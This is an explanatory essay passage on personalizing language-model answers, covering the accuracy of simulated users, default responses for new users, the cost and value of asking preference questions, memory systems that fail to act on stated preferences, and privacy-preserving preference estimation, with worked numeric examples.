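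Studies seem to conflict on whether simulations flatten minority views. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that for half of the survey questions tested, models produced claims that agreed with the question whatever demographic profile they were given. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues had four language models answer survey questions as particular people, the models exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. In the simulations, political views explained 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 10% in reality.

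The two findings are compatible, because a simulation can make people too similar within each group and also make the groups too different from each other. If differences between groups account for 10 units of variance and differences within them for 90, group membership explains 10% of the variance. Cutting the within-group variance to 5 raises that share to 67%, even though the differences between groups stay the same. The models also inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold. With or without that inflation, the simulated data leave out people who disagree with their own group.

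Knowing more about the person doesn't reliably fix this. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) reports that detailed personas did not systematically improve on featureless ones. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether real users would be satisfied with personalized research reports, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer. Simulations can also be least accurate for the groups where testing is most needed. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with participants from four countries and found the simulations least accurate for speakers of AAE and Indian English.

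Chen and colleagues found that models reproduce the spread of a population's answers fairly well when asked for percentages instead of one person's answer. Simulated users are therefore reasonable for debugging a system or testing whether it can learn preferences planted in them, but not for replacing comparisons from minority users.

### What to show a new user

Until a new user gives feedback, the system can follow the population average, follow the average of a group the user belongs to, give a neutral response, or ask the user what they prefer. In the earlier example, a long answer is worth 10 to Anna and 2 to Ben, a short answer is worth 2 to Anna and 10 to Ben, and a medium answer is worth 7 to both. Suppose 90% of new users are like Anna, and having to answer a question reduces the value a user gets by c.

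| Default | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average (long answer) | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |
| Neutral response (medium answer) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Question, if the system always acts on the reply | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

Defaulting to the population average is best for most people but worst for Ben. With nine users like Anna for every one like Ben, a neutral response lowers each Anna's score by 3 points and raises Ben's by 5. The neutral response has the higher average score only if neither kind of user makes up more than 62.5% of the population.

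The min-max regret rule of Chidambaram and colleagues can produce a neutral response when users' types are unknown. Their method trains a separate model for each type it infers, then trains one model for everyone in repeated rounds, giving more weight to the types with the most regret, meaning those that lose most compared with their own model. With simulated users based on opinion polls from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training. In the example, the long answer has a regret of 8 for Ben and the medium one has a regret of 3 for both users, so the rule picks the medium answer. It would do so even if only one user in a million were like Ben, which is hard to justify for something as harmless as length. The rule makes more sense when a bad response could do serious harm.

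Group averages seem to offer a compromise. Suppose 95% of a larger group and 70% of a smaller one prefer long answers. Both groups should start with long answers, but the smaller group's default is now +0.4 instead of +0.8. With k = 20, a member of the smaller group who always wants short answers needs 8 comparisons to bring the estimate to zero instead of 16. In the larger group, such a person needs 18 instead of 16. An accurate group average helps many people, but those who differ from a group that mostly agrees need slightly more comparisons to correct the default.

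An inaccurate group default is much worse. If a language model supplies the group averages and triples the gap between them, it will estimate that only 20% of the smaller group want long answers, so the group's default will be short ones. The 70% who want long answers, as most other users do, will then start with short ones because of a stereotype, and the group's average will fall from 7.6 to 4.4. The inflated gaps that Chen and colleagues measured make this a realistic risk. An operator who uses group defaults should calculate them from real users' comparisons and check that they predict new members' choices better than the population average does.

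People also seem to prefer being asked what they want to having it inferred. Participants surveyed by Kirk and colleagues viewed methods that ask for judgments or stated preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

### What a question costs and what it achieves

In the example, a question raises Ben's result by 8 and leaves Anna's unchanged, but both have to answer it. Asking beats using the population average only if c is below 0.8. If the answer applies to 50 later conversations, asking is worthwhile for c up to 40. Operators should therefore ask about lasting preferences and avoid interrupting people over details of a single request.

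Asking users useful questions about their preferences is difficult. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to ask about preferences led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic one. Part of the problem is that each user cares about only a few of the possible criteria. If a user cares about three of 15, questions about five criteria chosen at random will miss all three 26% of the time.

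Their system, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It asks five questions, choosing each based on earlier replies, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. Its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a much larger model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The learned patterns mattered most, and adapting the questions saved about one question per conversation.

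But predicting a user's preferences from typical combinations is a milder form of stereotyping. If most people who want detail also want worked examples, someone who wants only the detail will get both unless one of CAPE's questions covers examples. The test used simulated users and excluded criteria that fewer than three users cared about, so it doesn't show how well five questions serve people with very rare preferences. Showing users the predicted profile and letting them correct it would help.

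A reply is also useful only if the system acts on it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% of the preferences users stated outright but acted on only 71.9%. If a system acts on Ben's reply 72% of the time and otherwise gives him the long answer, his average is 7.8 instead of 10. For a single conversation, the highest acceptable burden of asking the question falls from 0.8 to about 0.6.

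Feng and colleagues also traced 722 failures in which one memory system, Mem0, recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Supplying the right passage of the conversation fixed 31% of them, and stating the preference plainly fixed another 53%. The remaining 16% failed even then. Storing a short, explicit statement of the preference and inserting it whenever it is relevant should therefore prevent most such failures. For a simple preference such as length, a setting that the software enforces is safer still.

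Explicit records may also reduce reliance on stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini on its own showed the bias towards stereotypical preferences described earlier, but memory systems built on it showed the reverse pattern.

### Users who decline to share data

A user who refuses to let the operator store any data can still use settings or state a preference at the start of each conversation. In a low-rank design, the server can also send several candidate responses with their basis rewards, and the user's device can apply ten privately stored weights to those rewards and choose the highest-scoring response. The device can fit the weights from comparisons that never leave it.

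This fails if everyone who cares about citations withholds their comparisons, because the shared basis then won't represent that preference. The operator could fix this by paying a small panel of people who care about citations and agree to share their comparisons.

Refusals can also distort the default. Suppose 90% of the users who share data want long answers, but only 50% of those who refuse do. A neutral response would be better for the second group, by 7 to 6 in the earlier example, but the stored data would not show this. An old survey method called randomized response could. Each person privately flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails lets a second flip decide the answer. If a share p wants long answers, the expected share of "long" replies is 0.25 + 0.5p. With 1,000 replies, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 3 points, and no single reply shows what that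 person wants. Some people will refuse even this, and guessing their preference from their age or nationality would ignore their refusal.
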